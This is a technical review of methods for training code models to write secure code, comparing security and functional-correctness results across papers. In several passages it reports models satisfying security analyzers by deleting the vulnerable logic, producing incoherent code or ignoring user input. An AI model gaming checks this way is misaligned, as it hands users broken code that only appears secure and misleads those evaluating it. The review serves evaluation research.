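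HumanEval may understate the loss of functional correctness from SafeCoder, as with SVEN. When Huang and colleagues retrained SafeCoder for five newer models, pass@1 on security-related tasks fell for all five, by up to 27 points.

### Untrained weakness types and languages

SafeCoder's security gains hardly extended to weakness types absent from its training data. On 15 tasks covering ten such types, the security rate rose from 57.7% to 67.4% on Mistral-7B, changed by about one percentage point or less on CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2, and fell from 61.4% to 57.4% on StarCoder-1B. If the training had made the models more careful in general, they should have improved on these tasks too.

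Transfer between languages was uneven. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on the ordinary data and SVEN's pairs, which are all in Python or C/C++, then tested it on the same weakness types in other languages. The table compares its security rates with those of two other models, one trained on no security pairs and one on all 1,268. It omits three tasks on which all three models scored 100%.

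| Task | No security pairs | Python and C/C++ pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, JavaScript | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path traversal, Ruby | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Path traversal, Java | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Command injection, JavaScript | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Command injection, Ruby | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, JavaScript | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, Go | 0% | 58% | 100% |
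| Cross-site scripting, Java | 16% | 92% | 100% |
| SQL injection, Go | 81% | 100% | 5% |

The model seems to have transferred particular repairs, which works where another language has a similar construction. If it had learned the general idea that a file name supplied by a user may lead outside a directory, it should have applied that idea in Ruby and Java as well as in JavaScript.

In the last row, the model's Go code became far less secure even though the added data contained eight Go pairs about SQL injection. Security also fell on a Python task about hashing a password, from 97% without security pairs to 93% with SVEN's pairs and 3% with all the pairs. The model may have learned from the added repairs to replace a broken hash function with a modern but fast one, such as SHA-256, without learning when that replacement is appropriate. A fast hash works well for checking whether a file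 has changed, but not for protecting passwords, because an attacker can try guesses too quickly.

### Where the preserved correctness comes from

In ablations of SafeCoder (experiments that remove one component at a time), He and colleagues removed the new security pairs, the masks and the unlikelihood loss in turn. Security fell each time, by 5 to 22 points, but HumanEval scores changed by at most 1.5 points, so none of these components explains why the models could still program. They didn't test removing the ordinary data alone, which would be the most direct way to find out whether that data preserved the models' programming ability.

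The nearest evidence is a comparison with SVEN-style training. In it, He and colleagues took two instruction-tuned models and trained all their weights on the security pairs alone, with SVEN's penalty for departing from earlier predictions. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.2 to 25.6. Heavier penalties protected correctness but reduced the security gain, and no setting matched SafeCoder on both. This suggests that the ordinary examples preserve correctness better than a penalty does. However, the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because SafeCoder also does security training alongside ordinary training rather than after it.

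Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on secure programs and another on the insecure versions, then compared how the weights had changed. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for changes in opposite directions. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.77 for plain fine-tuning on six models, and from 0.16 to 0.58 for SafeCoder-style training. Part of what the models learned was therefore the same whether the code was secure or not, which is another reason to separate the effects of security from those of extra training. If a model trained on secure code writes clearer code, comparing it with a model trained on the insecure halves of the same pairs would show whether security contributed to the improvement.

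Model editing changes selected weights directly instead of continuing normal training, and it can do more harm. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that it often makes code more secure but less correct. The effect was especially strong for DINM, an aggressive method that distorts internal representations the model also uses for ordinary code.

### ProSec

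*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the missing experiment. Its method is for models that have already finished instruction tuning, and it generates its own training data because repaired vulnerabilities are rare in public code. A general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rewrites ordinary programming tasks so that solutions are more likely to contain a particular weakness. The model being hardened then attempts these tasks. When a static analyzer flags its code, the same model receives the analyzer's finding and writes a repair.

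Preference optimisation trains a model to favour the repaired program (the preferred answer) over the vulnerable one (the rejected answer). ProSec does this with a loss called SimPO, in which y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens.

```
Δ = (β / |y_w|) · log P(y_w)  −  (β / |y_l|) · log P(y_l)
L = − log σ(Δ − γ)
```

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the preferred answer's lead, Δ, grows past the margin γ. The constant β sets the scale.

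Xu and colleagues found that a model trained on security pairs alone overuses whatever appears only in the repaired code. If every repair contains a call to a sanitising function, which strips dangerous characters from text, the model may add that call everywhere. In a program that just prints text to the command line, the call can change the output. This side effect comes from copying a pattern rather than from a general increase in care.

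ProSec also trains directly against one form of broad carefulness, the use of security checks in code that doesn't need them. It does this with a second set of pairs that have harmless instructions. In these pairs, the preferred answer is the model's normal code, and the rejected answer is the repaired code from the corresponding security task.

Xu and colleagues then varied the share of these ordinary pairs in an experiment on Phi-3-mini.

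| Training | Vulnerable programs | pass@1 on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| Security pairs and 10% of the ordinary pairs | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| Security pairs and 30% of the ordinary pairs | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| Security pairs and 70% of the ordinary pairs | 25.6% | 45.1% |

The model trained on the fewest ordinary pairs had by far the lowest vulnerability rate, but probably in large part because it had lost almost two thirds of its ability to solve ordinary tasks. The analyzer may also have passed programs that avoided the task. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model asked for a program that lists a directory can avoid an alert by writing one that runs a fixed command and ignores the user's input.

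The full ProSec method reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 7 to 26 points on all five models tested. Compared with the untouched models, pass@1 on a multilingual version of HumanEval rose by 1.8 to 9.0 points on four models and fell by 1.1 on the fifth. Xu and colleagues suggest that pass@1 rose because the security tasks were harder practice than usual, but another of their experiments suggests that the ordinary pairs may explain the gains instead. Preference training on SafeCoder's security data alone left Phi-3-mini's pass@1 at 43.4%, barely above the original 42.8%. Adding ProSec's ordinary pairs raised it to 46.1% and hardly changed the share of vulnerable programs.

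ProSec's evaluation does not test on weakness types or languages held out of training, and the only code qualities it measures are security and correctness.

### Localized Preference Optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduced Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which adds masks to preference training. The researchers had GPT-4o write 9,987 pairs of secure and insecure Python programs covering 431 weakness types, each with an explanation of the flaw and the repair. In the first stage of training, the model learns to write the explanation followed by the secure program. In the second, it learns to prefer the secure program, y⁺, to the insecure one, y⁻.

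```
Δ = (β / |y⁺|) · Σ_t m⁺_t · log P(y⁺_t)  −  (β / |y⁻|) · Σ_t m⁻_t · log P(y⁻_t)
L = − log σ(Δ − γ)  −  α · Σ_t (1 − m⁺_t) · log P(y⁺_t)
```

The masks m⁺ and m⁻ restrict the preference to tokens that differ between the programs. The last term, with weight α = 0.05, trains the model on ordinary next-token prediction for the remaining tokens of the secure program. It serves the same purpose as the general data in SafeCoder.

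Without that term, the share of StarCoder2-7B's programs with an analyzer alert fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, but pass@1 on HumanEvalX, a version of HumanEval, fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. According to the paper, this happens because models can satisfy the preference loss by writing incoherent code, in which the analyzers find nothing wrong. The model that appeared most secure was damaged, as in ProSec.

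The table shows pass@1 for the original model, then after each stage of training. MBXP is an extended version of MBPP.

| Model | HumanEvalX (%) | MBXP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2-2.7B | 47.0 → 50.5 → 51.3 | 42.8 → 57.5 → 57.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.4 → 36.5 → 37.2 | 36.1 → 44.3 → 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4 → 37.1 → 28.7 | 32.5 → 45.5 → 42.1 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 33.2 → 38.2 → 38.9 | 42.1 → 47.5 → 44.9 |

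Every model scored higher after training than before, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first stage. The preference stage lowered all four models' MBXP scores and erased most of Mistral-7B's gain on HumanEvalX. The paper describes the data as good instruction-tuning material, and practice in following programming instructions is probably enough to explain the improvement.

The prompts for the security tests asked the model to explain possible flaws before writing code, while those for the coding tests asked for code straight away. The pass@1 scores therefore don't show how often the model's programs work when it explains possible flaws first. *SecPI* (2026) and the reinforcement-learning method PurpCode take security reasoning further, using models that reason before they answer.

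LPO's gains extended to weakness types removed from the training data. The researchers removed every type that appears in two of their security benchmarks and retrained StarCoder2-7B. On SecurityEval, one of these benchmarks, the share of programs with an alert fell from 56.3% to 16.6%, compared with 11.4% after training on all the data. This is much stronger transfer than SafeCoder's. But hundreds of weakness types overlap, so the remaining pairs may have contained many of the same repairs. The test also didn't check whether the programs worked, and both the training data and the evaluation were limited to Python.

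The researchers also read some of the failed programs and found side effects that their benchmarks didn't count. The models sometimes added extra `try`/`except` blocks, which handle errors in Python, or looked for wrapper functions to replace simple calls to risky libraries. The models may have learned the extra error handling from their training data, which is a simpler explanation than that they became more careful in general. In one training pair, the insecure program downloads a web page with certificate checking switched off. The secure version switches it on, sets a time limit, checks the server's response and puts the whole request in a `try` block. The mask marks everything that differs between the two programs, so the model is trained on the error handling as well as the security fix.

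Further rounds of security repair made the training data worse. In one example, GPT-4o had to fix a function that passes a file name to a system command. After three rounds, the function put the name through `shlex.quote`, which adds quotation marks for a command shell, and then ran the command without a shell. Either protection makes sense alone, but together they break on a name such as "my report.txt" because the quotation marks become part of the name. A StarCoder2-7B model trained on three rounds of repairs scored 36.5% on HumanEvalX instead of 38.9%, and its code was no more secure.

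Wang and colleagues built their method, SecVecCoder, on LPO. They train one copy of the model to prefer secure code and another to prefer insecure code. They then add the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtract a multiple of the second's. With LPO, the two sets of changes point in clearly opposite directions on four models and are almost unrelated on the two StarCoder2 models. SecVecCoder raised the joint score by 2.1 to 36.0 points across six models, and by up to 39.1 points on untrained weakness types. The joint score can rise because more programs work or because more are secure, so the gain on untrained types alone isn't enough to conclude that security knowledge transferred.

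### DeepGuard

DeepGuard also changes the model's weights, but most of its effect may not come from that change. Huang and colleagues trained the model on SVEN's 803 pairs together with a small network, the analyzer, which takes the model's top four layers as input and scores how secure each token looks. They used several layers because, in four of five models, signs of a vulnerability were easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last. The training loss has three terms.

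```
L = L_gen + 0.5 · L_sec + 1.0 · L_KL
L_sec = max( 0, margin − (s_secure − s_vulnerable) )
```

L_gen is ordinary next-token training on the secure programs, and L_sec trains the analyzer to score the secure program higher, on average, than the vulnerable one. L_KL keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. Removing L_KL from the training of Seed-Coder-8B reduced pass@1 from 86.6% to 74.1% but raised the secure share of its working programs from 93.2% to 98.5%.

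During training, DeepGuard also keeps a tally for each token in the vocabulary. The tally rises when the token occurs in secure programs and falls when it occurs in vulnerable ones. When the model writes code, DeepGuard adds a bias based on this tally to the model's score for every possible next token. The bias is stronger if the analyzer rates the prompt as risky, and it stays the same for the whole program. At most, it multiplies a token's odds relative to a neutral token by about 2.7.

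Huang and colleagues tested the new weights with and without this bias. The first three columns refer to the CodeGuard+ security tasks.

| Seed-Coder-8B | pass@1 | Secure share of working programs | Joint score | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.9% | 72.8% | 61.8% | 77.4% |
| New weights, no bias | 84.8% | 72.5% | 61.5% | 79.6% |
| New weights and bias | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% | 72.1% |

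The new weights alone did not make this model's code more secure, so its apparent security improvement depended on a fixed bias toward certain tokens. The same bias lowered HumanEval scores by 4.9 to 7.5 points on the three models tested, even though those exercises involve almost no security risk. On the security tasks, the full method raised pass@1 by about two points on two of five models and lowered it by 0.6 to 4.4 points on the other three.

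On 12 tasks covering four weakness types absent from DeepGuard's training pairs, the secure share of working programs remained high on all five models. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence of generalisation, but the token tallies suggest that the models may simply favour tokens common to many repairs. `if`, `return`, `not` and `NULL` have some of the highest tallies, while `format`, `os` and `sql` have some of the lowest. Many repairs consist of a check followed by an early exit, so favouring the first group could help against several weaknesses at once. The training pairs and tests used only Python and C/C++, so transfer to other languages remains unknown.

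A constant push towards `if` could also add unnecessary branches and so raise the code's cyclomatic complexity. Huang and colleagues measured security, correctness and speed, but not complexity, readability or error handling.

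## What broke when security and correctness were tested on the same code

The original evaluations of SVEN and SafeCoder graded security on one set of programs and correctness on another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) ran security analyzers and functional tests on the same programs. It compared SVEN's learned prefixes, SafeCoder's instruction tuning, a prompt-rewriting method called PromSec, and Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, which it calls CodeGuard+ after the benchmark Fu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Much of the code that looked more secure after hardening had stopped working. The study also compared each task's results before and after hardening, which gives some evidence about why the code stopped working.

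### PromSec

PromSec changes neither the model nor its decoding. Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *PromSec*, describe a loop that rewrites the prompt until a static analyzer finds nothing to report:

1. The language model writes a program from the user's prompt, and an analyzer (Bandit, for Python) counts the weaknesses. If there are none, PromSec returns the program.
2. Otherwise, software converts the program into a graph, usually of its control flow. A separately trained neural network edits the graph to remove weaknesses while keeping it similar to the original.
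3. Software turns the edited graph back into code, and the language model writes a prompt that could have produced that code.
4. The language model writes a new program from the new prompt, and the loop starts again, for up to 20 rounds.

The loop approximates a search for the prompt *p*\* that minimises a weighted sum.

```
p* = argmin over p of [ α · k(c) + β · d(c, c0) ]
```

Here *c* is the program generated from prompt *p*, k(c) is its number of weaknesses, and d(c, c0) is its functional distance from the original program c0. Nazzal and colleagues set both weights to 1. They estimate the distance by comparing graphs, so the loop never runs a program to see whether it works. The new prompt also describes the repaired code rather than the user's request, so a requirement lost in one round may never return.

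The original evidence that PromSec preserves functionality is thin. Nazzal and colleagues ran 20 purpose-built programs before and after repair on the same random inputs, and all 20 gave the same outputs as before. They compared PromSec with a baseline that prompted the model repeatedly, usually with details from the analyzer's report, and kept the version with the fewest weaknesses. The analyzer found no weaknesses in the baseline's final programs, but only 5 of the 20 still behaved as before.

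### Two benchmarks and three analyzers

Dai and colleagues used two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. SecCodePLT has 1,201 tasks labelled by weakness type. They had to create tests for these, so they used a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to write the inputs and ran each task's reference solution to get the expected outputs. The expanded set, SecCodePLT+, has an average of 7.5 tests per task.

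The tests covered five open models (CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral-7B and StarCoder-1B) and two commercial ones (GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o). Only PromSec could be applied to the commercial models, because the other methods need access to a model's weights or decoding.

A program counted as secure only if none of three analyzers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, raised an alert. Pass rates depended heavily on the analyzer. CodeQL passed nearly all BigCodeBench programs from every model, hardened or not, so it could hardly have detected an improvement. For Qwen2.5-Coder hardened with SafeCoder, CodeQL passed 98.8% of programs, while Bandit passed 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

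Even together, the three analyzers miss many vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues inspected a sample of SVEN's output by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs, of which Bearer had flagged nine, Bandit three and CodeQL two. Two language models used as judges flagged 20 and 21 of the vulnerable programs, but also 18 and 21 of the 21 secure ones, which makes them useless for this purpose. In the results below, "secure" therefore means only that no analyzer raised an alert.

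### SAFE@1

Dai and colleagues added SAFE@1, a version of the joint score that gives partial credit for correctness but none for insecure code. For one program, let *s* be 1 if it is secure and 0 if not, and let *r* be the share of functional tests it passes.

```
SAFE@1 = s · (e^r − 1) / (e − 1)
```

A secure program that passes half its tests scores (e^0.5 − 1) / (e − 1), or about 0.38, and one that passes 90% scores about 0.85. The exponential formula gives mostly broken programs little credit. An insecure program scores 0 even if it passes every test, and so does a secure one that passes none. The benchmark result is the average score across all tasks.

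### PromSec on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

The commercial models have the most complete published figures. These are the results on BigCodeBench:

| Measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo with PromSec | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs without a Bandit alert | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Programs without a Bearer alert | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| pass@1 | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
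| Average share of tests passed | 76.6% | 58.1% | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| Joint score | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| SAFE@1 | 0.445 | 0.381 | 0.479 | 0.477 |

On GPT-3.5, Nazzal and colleagues' default model, PromSec raised the share of programs without an alert by about 9 points with either analyzer. But it lowered pass@1 by 19 points, so fewer programs were both working and secure. On GPT-4o, it improved security less and lowered pass@1 by 14 points, and the changes in the joint score and SAFE@1 were not statistically significant.

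On GPT-3.5, PromSec lowered the average share of tests passed by 18.5 points, almost as much as the 19.1-point drop in pass@1. If it had introduced small mistakes that fail one test out of five or six, the average would have fallen much less than pass@1. Most of the newly broken programs therefore probably failed nearly all their tests, as a program does if it crashes at once or has lost its main logic.

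Dai and colleagues found significant changes in the BigCodeBench joint score in 14 of 19 comparisons on the open models. Constrained decoding produced two of these changes, both improvements, on CodeLlama and Mistral. It had an advantage because the researchers chose its constraints after seeing which weaknesses the analyzers had found in the unhardened model's code. The other methods mostly lowered the joint score, and PromSec more than halved it on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder.

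SecCodePLT+ provides less evidence about the methods because the models could do so few of its tasks. Without any hardening, GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of them. The tests may be part of the reason, since expected outputs taken from a single reference solution can require details that the task doesn't specify. Only two of the 21 comparisons on this benchmark showed a significant change in the joint score.

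### From working to broken

The 2025 version of the study, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, contains a full table of what happened to programs that worked before hardening. Each cell in the BigCodeBench excerpt below shows how often hardening replaced a working program with a broken one that had no alert. The percentage before the slash is for working programs that had an alert before hardening, and the percentage after it is for those that had none.

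| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 18.8 / 69.0 | 22.8 / 73.0 | 11.9 / 33.6 | 12.9 / 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.6 / 33.9 | 1.0 / 20.6 | 1.0 / 16.8 | 35.8 / 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 / 59.5 | 13.7 / 28.4 | 21.2 / 39.6 | 43.2 / 69.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.3 / 72.5 | 13.9 / 84.1 | 0.0 / 8.7 | 30.6 / 62.3 |
| StarCoder-1B | 40.0 / 68.4 | 0.0 / 52.6 | 80.0 / 57.9 | – |
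| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | – | – | 20.3 / 31.3 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 8.1 / 16.7 |

Before hardening, 146 of DeepSeek-Coder's working programs raised an alert. After hardening with SVEN, the model's programs for 69 of those tasks (47.3%) raised no alert but didn't work. A security benchmark without functional tests would have counted these as 69 successful repairs.

The numbers after the slash are more surprising because they cover programs that worked and had no alert, so hardening had nothing to fix. SVEN still broke 132 of DeepSeek-Coder's 222. The pattern is similar on SecCodePLT+, with losses of 15% to 77%, but these percentages are often based on only about 40 programs. In the BigCodeBench table, the 80% for constrained decoding on StarCoder probably means four programs out of five.

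Hardening also sometimes made secure code insecure. On BigCodeBench this happened to at most 1.6% of the programs that worked both before and after hardening, but on SecCodePLT+ PromSec made 24.4% of DeepSeek-Coder's secure working programs insecure. In one task, Qwen2.5-Coder had to copy a spreadsheet and return the contents of the copy. The unhardened model read the data with a Python library and wrote it to a new file. Under constrained decoding, it pasted the two file names into a shell command, which lets an attacker inject commands. If constrained decoding led to more careful code in general, it should have made that choice less likely.

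### Would a second run have done the same?

Some of these programs would have broken without any hardening. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Sida Wang (2025) measured this variation on many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, when two models answer the same questions, it typically adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. Fixing the random seed helps little because it reproduces the answers only on exactly the same model.

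The transition table is especially prone to this effect because it includes only programs that worked at first. Suppose an unhardened model always solves 300 tasks and solves another 200 half the time. About 400 of its programs work in the first run. In a second run, about 50 of those 400 fail, so 12.5% of the working programs appear to have broken although the model is the same. About 50 tasks that failed the first time now succeed, but the table has no column for them.

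Dai and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder three times with consistent results, but they didn't publish a transition table for two runs of the same unhardened model. Their other figures allow a rough check. Chance failures and successes balance out on average, so a second run should leave pass@1 about the same. On 1,140 tasks, the difference in the number solved between two runs of one model has a standard deviation of at most 24. Chance therefore can't explain the losses with PromSec, which reduced the number of tasks solved by 218 for GPT-3.5 (from 579 to 361) and by 162 for GPT-4o.

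The smallest losses in the table also give a rough upper limit on how many programs each model would break by chance. Constrained decoding broke 6 of Mistral's 69 secure working programs, whereas SafeCoder broke 58. On Qwen2.5-Coder, constrained decoding broke 52 of 310 and PromSec broke 239. Constrained decoding also writes every program afresh, so chance alone probably breaks no more than about 9% of these programs on Mistral and 17% on Qwen2.5-Coder. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because constrained decoding raised both models' overall pass rates and may have prevented some chance failures.

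The smaller losses are much harder to attribute to hardening. Qwen2.5-Coder lost 20.6% of its secure working programs with SafeCoder, and DeepSeek-Coder lost 39.6% with constrained decoding, but the joint score hardly changed in either case (p = 0.74 and p = 0.95, respectively). Roughly as many other tasks must therefore have gained a secure working program. Some of these gains may be real security repairs, but a second run of the unhardened model would also produce losses and gains that cancel out.

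PromSec's losses among secure programs are unexpected, because the loop Nazzal and colleagues describe returns a program without alerts unchanged. PromSec may have started from a fresh first draft, which could fail by chance or set off an alert and enter the loop. That might explain much of the 16.7% loss on GPT-4o, but it is unlikely to explain the 77.1% loss on Qwen2.5-Coder, so some other part of the process probably damaged the code.

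### Removed code and junk code

To find out how the programs had broken, Dai and colleagues read every DeepSeek-Coder program on BigCodeBench that no longer triggered an alert but had stopped working. The table shows their percentages converted to counts.

| Type of failure | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed code: the vulnerable part is gone | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
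| Junk code: nonsense, such as one word repeated | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code unrelated to the task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but the analyzers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

Removed code accounts for 75% of SVEN's failures and 92% of PromSec's. Running the unhardened model a second time would be unlikely to produce failures of this kind, because a model that solves a task half the time usually fails by writing flawed code rather than by leaving out the risky part.

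In one example of removed code, from constrained decoding, the task was to create a given number of text files in a directory, write a random digit into each and move each file's cursor back to the start. The unhardened model created the directory if necessary, wrote the files in a loop, reopened each one to reset its cursor and returned the number of files. Its program passed every test, but it used the directory name exactly as the caller supplied it, which the study counts as path traversal. With constrained decoding, the model wrote only the import lines and the function's header. This code used no files, so no analyzer could find a dangerous use of a path.

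This task has no obvious secure solution. The usual repair for path traversal checks that the path is inside a permitted directory, but this task lets the caller choose any directory. A model can avoid the analyzer's warning only by adding a restriction, which may make the code fail the tests, or by not accessing the files at all. BigCodeBench wasn't designed to test security, so it may well contain other tasks where the flagged operation is the one the user asked for. On such tasks, some of the lost correctness comes from a conflict between the analyzer and the task rather than a poor repair.

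### The same problem on CodeSecEval

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* reached a similar result on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks covering 44 weakness types, with tests for functionality and security. It used the hardened models and prefixes that the methods' developers had released, and ran PromSec with GPT-3.5. All figures are shares of the programs each method should have produced, including those it failed to produce.

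| Outcome | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Non-functional | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Ran, but failed the tests | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Functional and secure according to the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| No CodeQL alert | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs were non-functional, but these are percentages of all expected outputs. Many outputs were still both non-functional and rated secure. CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's programs, so at least 58.5% were both. The same calculation gives minimums of 32.9% for SVEN and 28.3% for SafeCoder.

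Two of PromSec's failures show what "non-functional" can mean. One task required a function that reads form data from a web request. PromSec's version treated the request as a dictionary and crashed as soon as the test called it, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. Another task required a function named `create_private_key`. PromSec produced a script that ran without the original weakness and generated and printed a sound 2,048-bit key, but the requested function had been lost over successive rewrites of the prompt, so the test had nothing to call.

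These results show how badly analyzers can overrate hardened code. They don't show how much hardening contributed to the failures, because the comparison includes no unhardened models. SVEN's prefixes ran on CodeGen, which solved only 7% to 19% of the simple HumanEval tasks before hardening, so many of its programs would have failed anyway. The paper also reports a stricter measure, which counts only programs that pass both the tests and every analyzer. The rates on this measure are higher than the rates for the tests alone, which is impossible, so the test results are safer to rely on.

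### Degradation or pattern avoidance?

Removing code looks like a crude form of pattern avoidance, in which the dangerous construction disappears and nothing replaces it. PromSec and constrained decoding don't change the model's weights, so lasting damage to the model can't explain the 79 programs from which they removed code. PromSec's loop encourages removal, because deleting a risky step reduces the number of weaknesses and the loop has no tests to detect the missing functionality.

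Fu and colleagues, in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, compared SVEN with the original CodeGen model on 33 tasks covering the nine weakness types in SVEN's training data. On 11 of these tasks, SVEN had a lower joint score even though its security rate was equal or higher. On one cross-site scripting task, SVEN raised the security rate from 22.8% to 100% but lowered the joint score from 18% to 4%. In another case, it tended to leave database queries unfinished, which kept user text out of dangerous places but meant the queries retrieved nothing.

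Pattern avoidance explains the losses among secure programs less well. SVEN broke well over half of the secure working programs on four of the five open models, and SafeCoder did so on two. A model that avoids dangerous patterns could still break these programs if it also avoids harmless code that resembles them, such as an ordinary file operation. However, losses this large on general programming tasks suggest degradation as well. SVEN's six junk programs support that explanation. But constrained decoding, which involves no training, also produced two, so forcing a model towards unlikely tokens can have the same effect.

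The two numbers can't show whether secure programs broke more often than insecure ones, even though the number after the slash is almost always higher. When an insecure program breaks, the table counts it only if its alert also disappears, whereas a secure program that breaks usually has no alert before or after. A breakdown by type of task would help separate degradation from pattern avoidance, but Dai and colleagues did not publish one.

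SafeCoder's uneven results are further evidence of degradation. It broke 84.1% of Mistral's secure working programs but only 20.6% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. If the failures came from repairs that the security pairs teach, the two rates should have been closer. The damage to Mistral is also hard to reconcile with the original SafeCoder results, where security training lowered that model's HumanEval score by only 1.5 points. BigCodeBench may expose damage that HumanEval's simpler exercises miss, or the replication may have trained or prompted Mistral in a way that didn't suit it.

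None of this is evidence that hardening makes the model more careful in general. The study measured only alerts and test results, so the surviving programs may have become clearer or better at handling errors. But removing code can misleadingly improve scores for those qualities, because an empty function is short, has the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity and triggers few linter warnings. A fair comparison has to use tasks on which the program works both before and after hardening. It also needs a control group from the unhardened model, because results vary by chance between runs.

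It is uncertain how far the results apply to current models, because the open models tested are small and old, and GPT-4o has long been superseded. Dai and colleagues argue that the problems come from the design of the methods and will persist on other models. The graph comparison in PromSec and the lack of functional tests in SVEN's training support that view, but the size of the loss depends on the model. PromSec broke far fewer of GPT-4o's working programs than of Qwen2.5-Coder's. More recent work still finds a trade-off in larger codebases. *RealSec-bench* (2026) reports that general security guidelines in the prompt often lead to code that doesn't compile.

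## PurpCode and SecPI: training reasoning models to think about security

SVEN, SafeCoder and their successors mostly train models on the differences between vulnerable and repaired code. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so a developer can instead train it to consider what could go wrong before it writes any code. In principle, this could also make the model more careful about problems other than security. For example, a model that reasons about how an attacker might misuse a file name might also consider what happens if the file is missing.

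### PurpCode's rule learning

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to write a safety analysis before answering. They argue that a model should learn security rules explicitly instead of inferring them from pairs of programs. Most of their training requests invite vulnerable Python code. They built these requests from 7,288 code snippets in which an analyzer had confirmed vulnerabilities, covering 90 types of weakness.

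In the first stage, rule learning, the model receives a request and a long prompt. The prompt contains instructions for analysing the user's intent, lists of allowed and forbidden content, and the coding rules relevant to that request, with good and bad examples. If the request is to load a YAML file, the model should mention improper input validation in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load`. The model writes eight responses, and automatic checks reject the bad ones. If any pass, one becomes a training example. The stage used about 32,000 requests, of which 12,000 concerned secure code and 8,000 were ordinary programming exercises. The rest were malicious requests and general security questions.

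The training examples replace the long prompt with a short safety message that forbids vulnerable code, so the model has to recall the detailed rules itself. Liu and colleagues kept this message during testing and also gave it to the untrained models, so their comparisons measure what training adds to a security prompt.

Some of the rules concern ordinary robustness. Resource leaks, such as files left open after an error, are among the most common weaknesses in the training data, and the long prompt recommends Python's `with` statement to prevent them. If the trained model closes its files more reliably, that improvement was a goal of the training, not spillover.

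### PurpCode's rewards

The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 requests. The model writes several responses to each request, and an algorithm called GRPO compares their rewards. For response *i* with reward r_i, the advantage is:

```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n) ) / std(r_1, …, r_n)
```

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The reward depends on the type of request:

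- **Secure coding:** 1 if the response contains code and the static analyzer CodeGuru reports no problem of medium or higher severity, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code.
- **Ordinary programming:** 1 if the code passes its functional tests, otherwise 0.
- **Basic security questions:** 1 if a language-model judge considers the answer appropriate, and 0 if it is a refusal, irrelevant or unsafe.

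The effect of the partial reward for refusals changes as training progresses. Suppose the model gives four responses to a coding request: two secure programs, a refusal and a vulnerable program, with rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. The refusal's advantage is about +0.2, so training encourages it slightly. If the other three responses are all secure programs, its advantage is about −1.7. Training therefore discourages refusals once the model can write secure code reliably. The security questions also discourage refusals, because the model has to answer them to get a reward.

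PurpCode's training includes functional tests, so a higher pass rate afterward would not be spillover either. But those tests apply only to the ordinary exercises, so a program written for a secure coding request can earn the full reward even if it does the wrong thing.

### What PurpCode did to coding ability

Each cell below gives the scores before training, after rule learning and after reinforcement learning. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more thorough tests. CodeLMSec measures security with CodeQL. CWEval, which Patir and colleagues also used, tests each program for both functionality and security.

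| Measure (%) | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ pass@1 | 79.9 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 83.5 → 81.1 → 83.5 |
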